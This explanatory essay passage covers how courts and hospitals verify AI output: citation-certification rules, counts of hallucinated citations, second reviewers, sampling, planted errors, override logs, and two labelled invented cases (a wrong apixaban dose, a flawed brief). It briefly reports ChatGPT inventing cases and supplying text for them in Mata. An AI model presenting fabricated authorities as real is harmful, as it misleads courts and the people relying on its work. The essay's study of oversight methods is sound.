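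Two newer rules appear narrower. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (Walter, 2026, *Rules Round-Up*). *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the court wanted one statewide approach. The federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit will require certification that a person has verified all authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, it can strike a document, dismiss an appeal or impose costs for violations. A lawyer could arguably satisfy either rule by citing a real case and quoting it correctly, even if the case does not support the argument, although the general duties to the court would still apply.

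Nobody has shown whether certificates reduce errors. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that they add almost nothing to Rule 11 and are not working. It cites more than 1,500 AI hallucinations that courts and opponents had caught in three years, including over 650 in roughly the first five months of 2026. Henderson, writing in November, reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin found fewer such cases worldwide this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. Neither count compares courts that require certificates with courts that do not. A fair test would check random samples of filings from both.

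The person who signs a filing may also not be the one who checks it. One California judge requires the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, the law professor Maura Grossman points out that lead lawyers in large cases rarely check the citations in every motion. She also expects some lawyers to avoid AI because of the paperwork. A federal judge in Colorado goes further in the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, which requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign. Each must certify that the filer "or another human" reviewed any AI-drafted language, so the certificate may still not name the reviewer.

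*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* describes a June 2023 order in which Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, required lawyers to disclose which AI tool they had used and how. He withdrew the order about a year later as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

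The *National Law Review* article proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, so that court software can reject any citation without a matching case. The article claims that an invented case could never pass because it would have no text, but ChatGPT supplied text for the cases it invented in *Mata*, so a fake might still pass. Another *National Law Review* article proposes mandatory links to authoritative legal sources, which would be harder to fake. Neither method has been tried as proposed, and neither would show whether a genuine case supports the argument.

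### Reviewers, samples, planted errors and logs

A named second reviewer is a common recommendation, and audit standards already require a record of who did the work, who reviewed it and when. A second reviewer helps only by finding what the first one missed:

**chance that an error survives = chance that the first reviewer misses it × chance that the second misses it too**

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and work independently, 9% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first and opens no sources before signing, 30% get through despite both signatures. The Alabama motions carried several lawyers' names, but nobody had opened the cited cases. A useful record would list the sources the second reviewer opened, and that reviewer needs the document early enough to read them.

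Sampling is a way to check outputs that people accepted without complaint, which would otherwise get no further attention. A hospital might pick 100 accepted recommendations at random each month and have a specialist check them against the patients' records. This takes nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. If the specialist finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Sampling can reveal a tool that often goes wrong or a department that has stopped checking, but it will miss most individual mistakes.

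Planted errors measure how well people check. Suppose a law firm puts 40 false statements into practice files and its lawyers catch 28, or 70%. If the same lawyers caught 12 real errors in similar work that month, the firm can estimate how many there were:

**estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught = 12 ÷ 0.70 = 17**

On this estimate, about five real errors got through. The figure is rough, because finding 28 of 40 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate of about 55% to 82%. It also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. A firm that planted only invented cases would overestimate its detection rate, since a database search exposes them.

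Qazi's team planted errors to measure how well people checked, but neither of their trials tested whether planted errors make people check more carefully afterwards. They might, if people came to expect them. A planted error in live work could reach a patient or a judge, so practice files are safer, although people may be more careful when they know they are practising.

An override log records what happens when a person and a model disagree. A hospital can learn little from the number of overrides alone, because a low number could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading its output. The log needs to include the person's first answer, the model's answer, the final answer and, eventually, the right answer. The hospital can then calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) for its own staff, which take into account cases where someone gave up a right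 answer for the model's wrong one. A count of overrides misses those cases.

A hospital could also use such a log to test a warning from a *JAMA* essay, reported by Medical Economics, that doctors who try to correct a superior model may make care worse. If most overrides proved wrong, the hospital could ask for stronger grounds for rejecting the model's advice. However, the right answer may take months to emerge, and sometimes never does. The log could also become evidence in a malpractice claim, which gives doctors a reason to keep it vague.

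### A drug dose, step by step

An invented case shows how these measures might work together in a clinic. An 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. Under the American label, patients like her take 2.5 mg twice a day if they meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. She weighs 71 kg and her creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL.

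A model recommends 2.5 mg and cites the label. Its rationale is that the patient is over 80 and has reduced kidney function. Her kidney function is reduced, as is common at her age, and the label is genuine. But she meets only one of the three conditions for this dose, so it is too low and could leave her at greater risk of a stroke.

| Step | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model works from the chart before the doctor gives a view, and its answer stays hidden | An echo of the doctor's own opinion | A wrong dose already in an old note |
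| The doctor writes down a dose and a reason | This error, if the doctor chooses 5 mg | This error, if the doctor also thinks 2.5 mg is right |
| The doctor compares the rationale with the chart | An invented symptom or an outdated blood result | This error, because both statements about her are true |
| The doctor opens the label and checks each condition | This error, because her creatinine is below 1.5 | A problem that the dosing passage does not mention |
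| The doctor looks for reasons against the drug or dose | Another medicine in her record that interacts with apixaban | A medicine that she buys herself and nobody has recorded |
| A pharmacist later checks a sample of accepted doses | The same misreading in many patients | Most single errors, and any harm already done |

The fourth step matters most here and takes perhaps two minutes. A doctor who only compared the rationale with the chart would find every statement correct and might prescribe the wrong dose more confidently. The hospital could also have software apply the three conditions, which would be more reliable than asking a doctor or a language model to remember them.

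### A brief, step by step

In a second invented example, a lawyer wants to argue that settlement talks paused the deadline for suing. A model drafts a brief citing four cases. The first does not exist. The second is real, but the quoted sentence comes from the dissent. In the third, talks did pause the deadline, but only because the parties had signed an agreement to pause it. A higher court overruled the fourth last year.

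| Step | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer outlines the argument before asking the model | A draft that answers a different question | The lawyer's own mistake about the law |
| The lawyer opens every case in a legal database | The invented case | The three real ones |
| The lawyer finds each quotation and reads the pages around it | The sentence from the dissenting judge | The signed agreement, if the judgment mentions it elsewhere |
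| The lawyer compares each case's facts and ruling with the sentence in the brief | The signed agreement | The later ruling |
| The lawyer looks up later decisions on each case and searches for contrary ones | The overruled case | A contrary case that the search terms do not find |
| A named colleague opens the main authorities and reads the argument | A misreading by the first lawyer | An error that both find convincing |

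A certificate that every authority exists and every quotation is accurate would cover little more than the second and third steps. After removing the invented case and the dissenting judge's sentence, the lawyer could honestly sign it even though the brief still misstated the law.

In a longer brief, the colleague could read only the six or seven authorities that the argument depends on. At ten minutes each, that would take little more than an hour. Anyone who adds a citation later has to put it through the same steps, or it could go unchecked like those in the Alabama motions.
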